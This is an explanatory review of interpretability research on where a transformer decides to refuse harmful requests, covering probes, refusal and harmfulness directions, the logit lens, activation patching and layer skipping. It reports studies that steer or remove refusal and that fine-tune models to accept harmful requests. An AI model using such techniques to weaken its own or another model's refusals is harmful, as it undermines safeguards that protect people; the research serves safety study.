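# Whether a transformer judges a request harmful early and carries the judgement forward, and how to test it

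## The question and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer users' messages and to decline some of them. It will usually refuse to help with a fraud, for example. Nearly all chat models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers before producing any word of the answer. The question is which layers produce the refusal. A layer partway up the stack may determine whether the model refuses, so that the layers above it only carry the result to the output. Alternatively, the layers above may still be forming the refusal, rewriting it or reversing it.

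A transformer does arithmetic on lists of numbers, so "judge" and "decide" are shorthand. It has "decided" by some layer if nothing the later layers do with the request will change whether the answer is a refusal. This matters in practice because engineers would like to save computation by running fewer layers. Li and Harris (2026) found in *SafeDepth* that two layer-skipping versions of a chat model gave harmful answers more often than the original model.

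### From the request to the first word of the answer

Before the network runs, the software around it wraps the request in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message starts and ends and where the answer should begin. It also cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The request tokens are the positions that hold the user's request. The template's closing markers follow them, and the decision position is the last token before the answer begins.

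Every token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The network keeps one such vector for each position and updates it layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream. If h(l) is the vector at one position as it enters layer l, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

where attention and the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) are the two parts of a layer, and the MLP works on the vector after attention has made its addition. The layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, write out what follows: the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that every attention part and every MLP has added so far.

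The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. For each position, attention computes a set of weights over only that position and earlier ones, then brings in a mixture of their information in those proportions. The marker at the decision position is the same for the poem and the fraud, so the vector there starts with no information about the request. All the information it later contains about the request arrives through attention, in one layer or another. At layer 20, attention draws on the request tokens' vectors after all the earlier layers have processed them.

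After the last layer, an output step turns the vector at the decision position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to pick the first token of the answer, which often indicates whether the model will refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) estimated refusal from this token without generating an answer, since each family of models they studied has a few stock openings for refusals: "I cannot" for Llama-3 and Gemma, "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" for Qwen. The first token is only a proxy for refusal, because many helpful answers also begin with "I".

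A transformer processes all the prompt's positions together in one pass through its layers. It then makes a new pass for each token of the answer, adding that token to the text before computing the next. Each of these passes can use information from the request through attention. A refusal of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred passes, and the decision position produces only the first token.

None of these parts contains a rule about harm. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 models before and after this later training. Harmful and harmless requests were already distinguishable inside the pretrained models, and the later training did not systematically make them more distinguishable.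 But in all 18 models, the MLPs pushed more strongly towards refusal words on harmful requests after the later training.

### Directions that separate requests

Much of the evidence depends on a difference in means. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the vector at one layer and one position for each request, averages the vectors in each set, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting vector points from the typical harmless state to the typical harmful one.

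In a two-dimensional example, three harmful requests give the states (4, 6), (5, 7) and (6, 5), and three harmless ones give (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries of a state and the direction, then adding the products, gives the state's position along the direction. For (4, 6), this is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2. The other two harmful states give 8.6 and 7.6, and the harmless ones give 2.2, 3.6 and 2.6. A cut-off at 5.3, halfway between the two groups' average positions, sorts all six correctly. A researcher can also use the difference to change a state. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless state (2, 3) produces (5, 7), which is one of the harmful states, and the later layers will treat it as such.

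Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, and the sets of requests are larger (Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each kind), but the arithmetic is the same. Comparing harmful with harmless requests gives a harmfulness direction, and comparing refused with accepted requests gives a refusal direction. If the model refuses every harmful request in the data, the difference mixes the two properties, and we can't tell from it alone which one the direction tracks. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the two directions can differ. Barez and colleagues add a caution about all such directions. For example, a direction that successfully steers refusal may be only one of several places where the network represents refusal.

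### Recognition, commitment and refusal writing

A sentence like "the model knows by layer 16 that the request is harmful" can mean at least three things.

Recognition means that a layer's state contains information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In the toy example, the first coordinate alone would be enough to separate them. The presence of this information doesn't show that the model uses it. A residual stream also holds information about the request's language, length and topic, and most of that has no bearing on whether the model refuses.

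The commitment depth is the layer after which changing what the model has read of the request no longer changes whether it refuses. Finding this layer requires intervening on the network as it runs, because observing the network's states doesn't show what would have happened if they had been different.

Refusal writing is the production of the words: the additions to the residual stream that raise refusal words over compliance words. Weng and colleagues give it an exact form. They apply the model's output step to a state partway through the network and compute

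R = log(sum of exp(score) over refusal tokens) − log(sum of exp(score) over compliance tokens)

just before and just after an attention part or MLP makes its addition. If R goes up, that part has written refusal. They then subtract the average rise on harmless requests from the average rise on harmful ones, because a part that pushes every answer towards "I'm sorry" is not responding to harm.

These can happen at different depths. In the trained models that Weng and colleagues studied, early attention contributed most to separating harmful from harmless requests, while the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64 per cent of the MLPs' positive contribution to refusal. Neither result establishes where the model commits to refusing. The late contribution could be the decision itself, or it could turn a decision already made in lower layers into words.

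### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that the network's state after some layer k, well before the last, determines whether the model will refuse, and that no later layer uses the request's content to form that decision again or change it. Persistence means that the decision reaches the output without any later layer forming it again or reversing it.

The hypothesis rules out re-evaluation, in which a layer after k uses the request's content to form or change the decision. Those later layers may still contribute heavily to writing the refusal. They may also go back to the request tokens for other purposes, such as naming the topic in "I can't help with forging a prescription". The hypothesis leaves open whether k is the same for every request. The model might settle on a decision at a lower layer for a blatant request than for an ambiguous one.

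General studies of depth lend some support to the idea that the judgement is made early. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, examined Qwen-2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one test they replaced a single token's state at some layer with an uninformative average and measured how much the predictions for the answer changed. The effect was markedly smaller in the second half of the network. Skipping a layer there also affected later layers and the output much less than skipping one in the first half. If the same holds for harmful requests, the upper layers mostly make small adjustments to a judgement already formed. But the tests used common-sense questions and mathematics problems, and an adjustment that hardly matters for a sum could still change whether a model refuses or complies with a borderline request.

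Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied refusal itself in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages with 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. They took harmful requests that the model normally answers and added a harmfulness direction to its states as it generated the answer. This produced refusals in 93 per cent of trials at layer 8, 47 per cent at layer 12 and 29 per cent at layer 14. They read the drop as a sign that the decision is settled around layers 11 and 12. That is reasonable, but the later layers may instead no longer respond to that particular direction, whether or not the decision has been settled.

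### The rival accounts

The closest rival hypothesis is that the model recognises harmfulness early but does not decide to refuse until later. The information is already in the residual stream, and late layers turn it into a refusal. The best argument for this is that pretrained models carry the information before they have learned to refuse because of it. Li and Harris tested the idea directly. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's states as input, on a Llama-3-8B model. At layer 16 of 32, it separated harmful from harmless requests with a score of 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Then they switched single later layers on or off while the model processed the prompt. With layer 21 running, the model declined to write a fake news report about a disaster. With layer 21 skipped, it wrote one, although the layer-16 probe had marked the request as clearly harmful.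 Skipping a single layer usually did not change a refusal, however. Counting each combination of a request and a layer as one case, it turned a refusal into compliance in 6 cases and left 170 refusals unchanged.

Another rival explanation is that no single layer settles the outcome. Each layer adds a little towards refusal or away from it, and the total decides. If the score R starts at −3 for a request and each layer adds 0.5, it reaches zero after six layers and favours refusal from the seventh. A milder request that starts at −5 favours refusal only from the eleventh. A researcher could report 7 and 11 as commitment depths, though neither layer does anything different from the others. This explanation fits the "Guess-then-Refine" pattern that Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) describe in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, in which early layers favour very common words and deeper layers gradually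 replace them with words that suit the context. It also fits a measurement by Kompella and Mahajan, who found that the distance between refused and accepted cases grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Some of that growth may occur only because the residual stream tends to get larger with depth.

On the override account, a lower layer favours one response, whether an answer or a refusal, and a later layer reverses it. *Write Back the Δ* (2026), reviewing work on depth, cites a finding that the last layers can shift predictions towards generic words of the kind that safety training rewards, which could turn a helpful draft into a refusal. In Sarvam-30B, by contrast, the last layer suppresses refusals that were, in some sense, already available. Kompella and Mahajan traced a strong push against refusal to the attention part of that layer, and when they halved its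 output, the model refused 54 per cent of the harmful requests it had been answering, with little loss of fluency.

All of these accounts locate the decision within one pass through the layers, but it may form over several tokens, each feeding into the next pass. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 during a single pass, refusal words became more likely at that layer, but the effect had vanished by the output. When they repeated the addition at every generated token, the model refused in 65 per cent of cases. Li and Harris found evidence against this explanation. In one layer-skipping model, running the skipped layers while it read the prompt cut harmful answers on a set of difficult requests from 41.67 to 9.6 per cent, whereas running them only while it wrote the answer cut them to 36.4 per cent. The results may differ because Sarvam-30B, the model Kompella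 and Mahajan used, writes out its reasoning before it answers and so has many more tokens over which a decision could form.

The rival hypotheses are compatible. A model could detect harm early, build up towards refusal over a dozen layers and still have a last layer that works against refusal.

### Why the architecture does not settle it

Under every account above, one would expect a harmfulness signal to stay readable up to the last layer, because residual connections carry all kinds of information forward by default. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes information as staying in the residual stream unless another layer actively deletes it. If layer 5 adds (3, 4) to the state and nothing removes it, a probe will find it at layers 6, 20 and 31, whether or not any layer ever uses it. However, an early decision may not survive,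 because later layers can delete it. The paper reports hints that some attention heads (the units that work in parallel within an attention part) and some MLP neurons clear out what earlier layers have written by adding its negative.

The hypothesis could be true even though attention gives every layer access to the request tokens. This access makes it possible for each layer to re-evaluate the request, but whether it does depends on the trained weights. A late layer may direct all its attention to the template markers instead.

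This is harder to test because, by the middle of the network, attention may already have copied a summary of the request onto the template markers that follow it. A late layer could then form the decision from the summary without reading the request tokens again. An experimenter who blocked attention to the request tokens at layer 15 would see no change, and might conclude that the decision was complete when only the copying was complete. The summary probably contains little detail. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) locates the refusal decision at marker tokens whose states vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, and reports that the moral content of the text is readable at the content's own positions but not at the markers. If this holds in general, a late layer that needed the details of a request would have to get them from the request tokens, and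 blocking attention to those tokens would show it.

### What each account predicts

Four kinds of test can help determine whether a transformer judges a request harmful early and carries the judgement forward. Two of them, probes and the logit lens, only observe the model's states. A probe predicts a label, such as harmful or harmless, from a layer's states, while the logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate state to see which words that state makes most likely. The other two, patching states and skipping layers, intervene in the model's computation.

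Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into the same place in another. Li and Harris tried this on a matched pair of requests, similar in wording and topic, of which only one was harmful. The harmless request asked for a tutorial on finding and repairing login weaknesses, and the harmful one asked for a tutorial on exploiting them. They copied the state at the decision position, at layer 16 of 32, from the harmful run into the harmless one. The answer then opened with a statement that the model was not capable of providing tutorials, but went on to outline the repairs. A random replacement of the same size had no such effect. In this single case, the patch transferred a tendency to refuse without transferring the harmful task.

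| Account | Probes | Lens readings | Patches | Skipped layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early decision that persists | By layer k, states predict the model's actual choice as well as the harm in the request | Refusal words may surface late, but the state at layer k already predicts them | After layer k, changing the harmfulness information no longer changes the outcome | Skipping a layer after k may spoil the wording but seldom changes refusal to compliance |
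| Early recognition, late decision | Harm is readable early; among equally harmful requests, the model's choice is readable only late | Refusal words rise late | Changing the harmfulness information still flips the outcome in late layers | Skipping one of the late deciding layers removes the refusal while harm stays readable |
| Gradual build-up | Prediction of the choice improves steadily, with no jump | Refusal words gain ground over many layers | The effect shrinks little by little with depth | Each skip shifts the balance slightly and flips only borderline requests |
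| Late override | Mid-network states predict the wrong choice for some requests | The lead passes from refusal to compliance words, or back, near the end | Restoring the overriding part to its state in another run brings back the earlier preference | Skipping the overriding layer does the same |
| Decision over several tokens | Prediction improves once the answer is under way | Readings at the decision position predict the full answer poorly | One patch fades; a patch repeated at each token holds | Skips during generation matter, as well as skips during the prompt |

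The first two rows of the patching column need careful reading. Replacing the entire state at the decision position in the middle of the network will change the outcome under both accounts, because the replacement carries both the harmfulness information and any decision. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter has to change the harmfulness information or the decision without changing the other, or find requests that the model recognises as harmful but still answers. Skipping layers can also give an ambiguous result. A layer that only produces the wording of a refusal is as necessary to the refusal as a layer that decides on it, so losing the refusal does not show which kind of layer was skipped.

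### What "early" means

Researchers use "early" loosely. A decision fixed at layer 15 of 32 comes after nearly half of the network's computation. Arditi and colleagues selected, for each of 13 chat models, the layer whose difference-in-means direction worked best for controlling refusal. Their choices range from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. Only two of the 13 are in the first third of the network, and nine are at the halfway point or later. The researchers excluded the last fifth of the layers to avoid directions that only represent particular output words, so they could not have selected a very late layer even if one had worked better.

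The layer at which a change appears depends on the measure as much as on the model. Hu and colleagues used mathematics problems to find the depth at which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, stops composing new features and starts refining. Comparing each layer's additions with the existing residual stream put the change at layer 20. The logit lens put it at layer 25 or 26, depending on the statistic. Layer numbering is a smaller problem. Arditi and colleagues count from 0, so their layer 12 is the thirteenth to run.

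## Where in the network harmfulness becomes readable

Researchers usually train a probe on each layer and plot the scores to find where recognition begins. In some models, the probes can separate harmful requests from harmless ones within the first few layers, while in others the separation is best near the last layer. Much of this variation comes from the choice of prompts and token positions.

### How a probe works

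The usual probe is a logistic regression. The researcher picks a layer, runs the model on a few hundred labelled prompts and records the residual stream at that layer, either at one token or averaged over several. The model's own weights stay fixed. The regression learns a list of weights w, one for each entry of the state x, and an offset b, so that

probability of "harmful" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

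comes out high for prompts with the harmful label and low for the rest. For the two-dimensional example in the previous section, w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −5.3 would do. The harmful state (4, 6) then gets a score of 1.9 and a probability of 0.87, and the harmless state (3, 1) gets −2.7 and 0.06.

Researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 3, 2 and 0.5, and three harmless ones score 1, 0 and −1. Of the nine pairs, only 0.5 and 1 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, which makes layers easy to compare, but it can make a probe look better than it is. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted harmfulness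 directions in 12 small models and got an average AUC of 0.982. At a cut-off that flagged only 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the same directions caught about 80 per cent of the harmful ones.

The probe's score has to come from prompts outside the training set, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit 400 prompts perfectly even if the labels are meaningless. A random split may not be strict enough. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) held out whole types of prompt at a time from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmful and harmless requests share alarming words. It also chose the layer using only the training prompts, because picking the best of 32 layers on the test prompts would favour a layer that scored well by chance.

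The researcher can also assign the labels "harmful" and "harmless" at random, retrain the probe and score it on held-out prompts. The AUC should drop to about 0.5. If it stays higher, information is leaking from the training prompts into the test, for example through duplicates. But a probe that relies on punctuation instead of harm will still pass this check, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link with punctuation.

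### Present in the state, but not necessarily used

Even a perfect AUC doesn't show that any later layer uses the information the probe reads. In the two-dimensional example, where either coordinate alone separates the two groups, a probe could put all its weight on the first coordinate while the later layers respond only to the second. The probe would have an AUC of 1, but changing the coordinate it reads would not affect the answer.

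Llorente-Saguer found something similar in 12 real models, including versions from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Harm was as readable in those versions as in the ordinary chat models, with AUCs within 0.003 of each other. The same work found two harmfulness directions in the same layer, one from the prompt's last token and the other from the largest value of each entry across the prompt's tokens. They were about 73 degrees apart, and removing the first from the states hardly affected detection with the second. So a probe finds a direction that works for one way of reading the state, and the network may use a different one.

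A low score can also mislead, because a simple method can miss information that is present. In the Qwen2.5 models, which have 24 layers, the AUC of the ordinary directions fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, but a measure based on the angle between the state and a fitted direction stayed above 0.95 on the same states.

### Early probes may be reading words

Standard sets of harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic, vocabulary and punctuation as well as harm. AdvBench, a common set of harmful instructions, covers crimes and attacks, while Alpaca, the usual harmless set, covers things like health tips. Every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does, and Llorente-Saguer found that this alone separates the two sets with an AUC above 0.99. A full stop and an ordinary word start with different vectors, so a probe at the last request token could score almost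 perfectly before the first layer has run. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before fitting any directions, but the differences in topic and vocabulary remain.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how much these differences matter. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95 per cent accurate, not far behind the probes. They then had another model replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged nearly four in five of the cleaned AdvBench prompts as harmful. When the researchers reworded the cleaned prompts, the probes correctly classified 96 per cent of them as harmless, so they had evidently been relying on phrasing as an easier cue than harmfulness. The language models themselves could tell harmful prompts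 from harmless ones. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, they were right at least 96 per cent of the time.

In those experiments, a probe on the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 97.9 per cent accurate on new prompts from the collections it had trained on, but caught only 23.3 per cent of the harmful prompts in a different collection. Probes on the middle and last layers caught 31.7 and 41.7 per cent of them. Recognition therefore seems nearly complete at the first layer when the test prompts come from the training collections, but most of it disappears when they come from a different one.

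Part of this collapse may be due to the cut-off, because a probe can rank unfamiliar prompts fairly well and still have its cut-off in the wrong place. When Tsatsos set a cut-off that caught 90 per cent of XSTest's harmful prompts, it caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench. Llorente-Saguer compared rankings instead, which may help explain why directions fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca still had an AUC of about 0.96 on other harmful collections.

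Researchers tracked the harmfulness direction at one middle layer of Olmo 3 7B through 39 snapshots of its training, from random weights to the finished chat model. The AUC on ordinary test prompts was already very high before training, because random weights still give different words different vectors, which was enough to separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Replacing the vocabulary of the test prompts lowered the early AUC for some kinds of harm to between 0.6 and 0.8. When the harmless prompts copied the structure of the harmful ones, the AUC was close to chance in the untrained network and mostly rose during training.

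### Matched pairs and alarming but harmless prompts

When a harmful and a harmless request share most of their words, a probe can rely much less on vocabulary. XSTest contains "How can I kill a Python process?" (stop a computer program) and "How can I kill a person?", and a probe that reacts to "kill" will get one of them wrong. The best classifier Tsatsos trained on the text alone reached an AUC of 0.728, while probes on the internal states of four pretrained models reached 0.878 to 0.931. These states therefore contain information about harm that counting words or letter sequences doesn't provide.

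The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous but are not matched one to one with harmful ones. The probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 there, against 0.640 for the text alone. At their default cut-off, they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of these harmless prompts but at most 3 per cent of everyday instructions, so they respond partly to the appearance of harm. Wang and colleagues trained their probes on standard collections instead of matched prompts, and those probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts.

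With better controls, harmfulness tends to become readable at deeper layers. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe at layer 8 separated two harmless collections from each other with an AUC of 0.866 but harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of only 0.643, so it was mostly detecting topic. A probe at layer 16 reached 0.933 on harmful versus harmless prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest, Tsatsos's selection procedure picked layers between 12 and 23 of 32. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that harm is easiest to read about two thirds of the way through the network in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

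In Llorente-Saguer's curves, by contrast, the AUC is above 0.92 from the early layers onwards in three of the four model families. The test prompts included XSTest's harmless half, but the harmful prompts came from other collections, so the two sets were not matched pairs. Taking the largest value across all tokens also favours early layers, because a probe can then detect "bomb" at the word's own position, whereas a probe at the last token can detect it only after attention has moved the information there.

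The layer where a probe does best can come well after the first layer where harmfulness is readable. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that probes for self-harm in online posts did best at the last or second-last layer of all four models tested. Self-harm may still have been readable earlier, since a probe's score can reach 0.9 in an early layer and then rise slowly through the rest of the network.

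### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Harmfulness and refusal may be readable at different tokens as well as different layers. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the request with the decision position in chat models from the Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2 families. The models refused far fewer harmful requests when the prompt left out the template's closing markers, which suggests that refusal forms on those markers.

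The researchers sorted plain requests into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Refused harmful requests formed one reference cluster, and accepted harmless requests formed the other. The informative cases were the model's mistakes, where it accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one, because refusal did not match harmfulness. For each layer, they measured which reference cluster the model's hidden states for these requests were closer to.

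At the last request token, the states for accepted harmful requests were closer to the harmful cluster, and those for refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless cluster. At the decision position the pattern reversed, and the states grouped by whether the model accepted or refused the request. The researchers also tested the other closing markers and the tokens just before the end of the request. Averaged over the middle layers, the last request token was the only position where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

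Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the pattern at the decision position, which is that the model may have misjudged these requests. If it answered a harmful request because it took it to be harmless, its state would sit among the harmless ones even if that position represented harm. Steering helps to test this. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the last request token and a refusal direction at the decision position. Adding either direction to the states for a harmless request made the models refuse it, so ordinary refusals do not distinguish the two.

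Their reply-inversion test makes the two predict different answers. It gives the model a request and asks whether it could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A harmful request now calls for a word of agreement, and a harmless one for a word that normally goes with refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* illustrates the results with two requests:

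| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | Added: "No" |
| Making a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | Added: "No" |

Changing the harmfulness direction reversed the answer in both cases, as expected if it represents harm. Adding the refusal direction produced "No" both times, even for the bomb request, where "No" means the request is harmless. The refusal direction seems to push the model towards refusal-like words regardless of their meaning in context. But answering "No" to a question about harm isn't a refusal to help, so the test doesn't show whether the refusal direction also represents declining a request.

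This is stronger evidence than the angle between the directions. In Llama2 their cosine is about 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. But Llorente-Saguer's two directions were also far apart, even though both came from comparing the same harmful and harmless prompts, so a large angle can result from reading different tokens.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the internal harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) similarly reports that models that became less safe as a side effect of training on reasoning could still recognise harmful requests. If the response changes while recognition stays the same, recognition alone cannot determine whether a model refuses.

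None of this shows when the decision occurs, though. The last request token comes before the decision position in the text, but the model processes both at every layer. It computes the layer 20 state at the last request token after the layer 10 state at the decision position.

### A signal that rises with depth

The hypothesis would be easiest to defend if harmfulness appeared at one layer and then stayed constant. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, found a steady rise instead. They fitted a harmfulness direction v(l) at each layer, using a difference in means that they corrected for the spread within each group. They then measured how closely the last token's state h(l) lined up with it:

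p(l) = h(l)·v(l) / (length of h(l) × length of v(l))

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, p stayed near zero for harmful prompts until about layer 8, rose through the middle layers and reached about 0.4 or more at the end. For harmless prompts it stayed flat or wavered around zero. The researchers report the same pattern in models from the Mistral, OLMo2 and Qwen3 families.

The residual stream tends to get longer with depth, which could raise a simple projection. It can't explain the rise that Mohammad and Bayazıt found, because they measured a cosine, which doesn't depend on length. For example, the state (3, 4) has length 5, so its projection on the direction (1, 0) is 3 and its cosine is 0.6. Multiplying the state by ten raises the projection to 30 but leaves the cosine at 0.6. Kompella and Mahajan measured distance, so growth in length could contribute to the widening gap they found in Sarvam-30B.

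The cosine can rise without any layer adding to the harmfulness signal. Suppose the first coordinate of (3, 4) is that signal. If a layer removes 2 from the second coordinate, leaving (3, 2), the cosine rises from 0.6 to 0.83 although the first coordinate hasn't changed. Later layers may likewise be removing other information. Mohammad and Bayazıt also fit a new direction at every layer, so the curve doesn't follow one fixed signal through the network.

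The detector's scores are a better measure of how much the later layers add. It classifies prompts from the shape of the curve, and its F1 is a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. On Llama-3.1-8B, the early third of the layers scored 80.4, the middle third 84.2 and the late third 84.9. On Mistral-7B, the late third did slightly worse than the middle third. The cosine keeps rising, but most of the improvement in separating the prompts comes by the middle of the network. Random directions scored 77.2, so the prompts must differ in many ways that have little to do with a specific harmfulness direction.

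An average could also look smooth if the value changed suddenly at different layers for different prompts. Mohammad and Bayazıt counted how often the value rose from one layer to the next. For jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusal training, it rose in 83 per cent of steps. A single jump with random variation elsewhere would give a figure near 50 per cent, so this looks like a gradual build-up. The figure for social stereotypes was 58 per cent, which is much weaker evidence of a build-up.

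These kinds of harm also became visible at different depths, around layer 7 for jailbreaks and layer 19 for stereotypes. The work on Olmo 3 7B gives a reason to expect such differences, because the directions for seven kinds of harm never merged into one. The directions for violence, other crime, financial crime and drugs stayed close together throughout training, while the one for privacy violations remained apart. A general harm probe averages over these directions, so the layer at which it first succeeds may be too early for some kinds of harm and too late for others.

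### What early readability means for the hypothesis

A layer cannot base a decision on information that has not reached it, so if harm became readable only in the last few layers, the hypothesis would be false for any decision based on harm. The results with matched prompts remove that objection for the middle of the network, but not for the first quarter, where probes may be detecting words and topics. A model might still decide very early by refusing because of an alarming word, which is the kind of mistake XSTest tests for.

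A probe for harm can't locate an early decision, because the decision would be a further step after recognizing harm. A probe for the model's choice comes closer. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment* includes a probe for the safety decision that uses only harmful requests, so it can't rely on the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. If such a probe predicted refusals as well at layer 15 as at any later layer, layer 15 would be a candidate for k, but the probe might only be detecting how blatant each request is, which would predict refusal even if the model had not yet decided.

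The steady rise is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The curve would go up whether the layers after k amplify a judgement the network has already made or process the request again and add to that judgement.

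## Reading refusal at each layer with the logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's output step to the intermediate state at each layer, which gives a list of likely next words at that depth. A researcher can then look for the layer where refusal words reach the top of the list. This comes closer to showing what the model is about to output than a probe for harm does, because the probe predicts a label that the researcher chose.

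### The logit lens and the tuned lens

For the state h(l) at one token position, the logit lens computes

p(l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(l)))

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output step, and W_U is a matrix with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the rescaled state by W_U gives one score per token. Softmax raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, so scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

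The model's output depends on h(l) plus everything the remaining layers add to it. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so its readings are the outputs of a model that lacks its upper layers and was never trained to work without them.

The method dates from 2020, when the blogger nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-2 and found that the readings converged fairly steadily on the final answer. It works less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked word was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The logit lens also systematically gave some words a higher probability than the model's real output did. In GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas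 the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. If "I" is one of these words in a chat model, the middle layers will appear to favour refusal even when the user asks for a poem.

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to fix this. It corrects the state before the output step:

p(l) = softmax(W_U · norm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l)))

The tuned lens has a separate matrix A(l) and vector b(l) for each layer. The researcher trains them on ordinary text to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output, and keeps the model's weights fixed. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the final output better. On conversations with Vicuna, a chat model built from the pretrained model LLaMA 13B, a tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well as one trained on Vicuna.

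The logit lens shows whether a state already favours a word in the form the output step uses, whereas the tuned lens shows whether the final output can be predicted from the state after a linear correction. The tuned lens is therefore a probe whose label is the model's own next word. It can detect a decision earlier than the logit lens, but it can also pick up signals that only correlate with the decision. For example, if the model refuses nearly every harmful request in the training text, the correction may learn to convert a harmfulness signal into probability for "I". Belrose and colleagues found that removing the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output. This is reassuring about the method in general, but they didn't test it on refusals.

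### A refusal score over four layers

Refusals can start with different words, so tracking a single word can miss some of them. Weng and colleagues use the score R from the first section, which compares a group of eight refusal tokens (including "I", "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable") with a group of eight compliance tokens (including "Sure", "Here", "First" and "Step"). The two groups are equally likely at R = 0, and the refusal group is about 20 times as likely as the compliance group at R = 3.

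Suppose a four-layer model has two words of each kind, and the logit lens gives these scores at the decision position for a harmful request:

| After layer | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Here" | R, harmful request | R, harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.62 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.81 | −2.30 |

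For the harmful request, R after layer 1 is log(e¹ + e⁰) − log(e² + e¹), or 1.31 − 2.31 = −1. Layers 2, 3 and 4 then raise it by 0.38, 0.62 and 3.81. For the harmless request, the same layers change R by 0.20, 0 and −1.50. Subtracting the harmless changes from the harmful ones leaves 0.18, 0.62 and 5.31, so the last layer accounts for 87 per cent of the increase in R that depends on harm.

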